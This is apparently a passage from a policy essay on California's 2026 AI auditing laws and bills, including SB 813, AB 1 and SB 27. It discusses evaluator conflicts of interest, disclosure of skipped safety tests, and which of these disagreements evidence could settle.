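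In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Johnson (2026) explains in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that conflicts of interest are a serious concern because evaluators audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to accept a weak explanation for a missing test. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators.

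In November a state report went further. It proposed that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These proposals would address both of ARI's main complaints. A regulator could also use the state baseline to determine which tests were required, without relying on the company's promises.

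AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53, followed on 7 December. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before both internal use and release. It would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers, defined as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. An evaluator working on site could learn of a cancelled test the same week. Evaluators assigned by the state should also have less incentive to please the company, though people who work beside a team every day can grow sympathetic to it.

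Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses AB 1, provided legislators fix its technical problems. He reports that the bill would lower the frontier model threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's. He also supports SB 27, a more aggressive bill introduced the same day, which could limit how fast companies advance their models.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Nobody outside the companies knows how often developers skip planned tests, or why. A disclosure rule would create a lot of paperwork and do little for safety if most cancelled tests were duplicates or had broken software, but the case for it would be strong if most were long, expensive tests that threatened to delay a launch. The AI Office could find out by asking every company the same question, and Illinois's audits could provide figures starting in 2028.

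Researchers could also test auditors by removing several tests from a realistic set of company files and counting how many of the gaps different audit teams find, with and without a list from the company. To examine the security objection, they could give one group of authorised attackers a list of untested areas and see whether it breaks the safeguards faster than a group without the list. To detect box-ticking, they could check whether companies copy explanations from one report to the next.

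Evidence can't settle how much delay is worth accepting to reduce a small chance of mass death, who should carry the burden of proof when nobody has run the test, or whether the public has a right to know about a gap that a competent regulator is already handling. Disagreements about values are often mixed with disagreements about facts. Mowshowitz writes that he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly. He changed his mind because he now thinks that AI able to improve itself could be less than a year away. That forecast can be checked against events, but his willingness to risk a badly run law is a value judgement that someone who shared the forecast could still reject.
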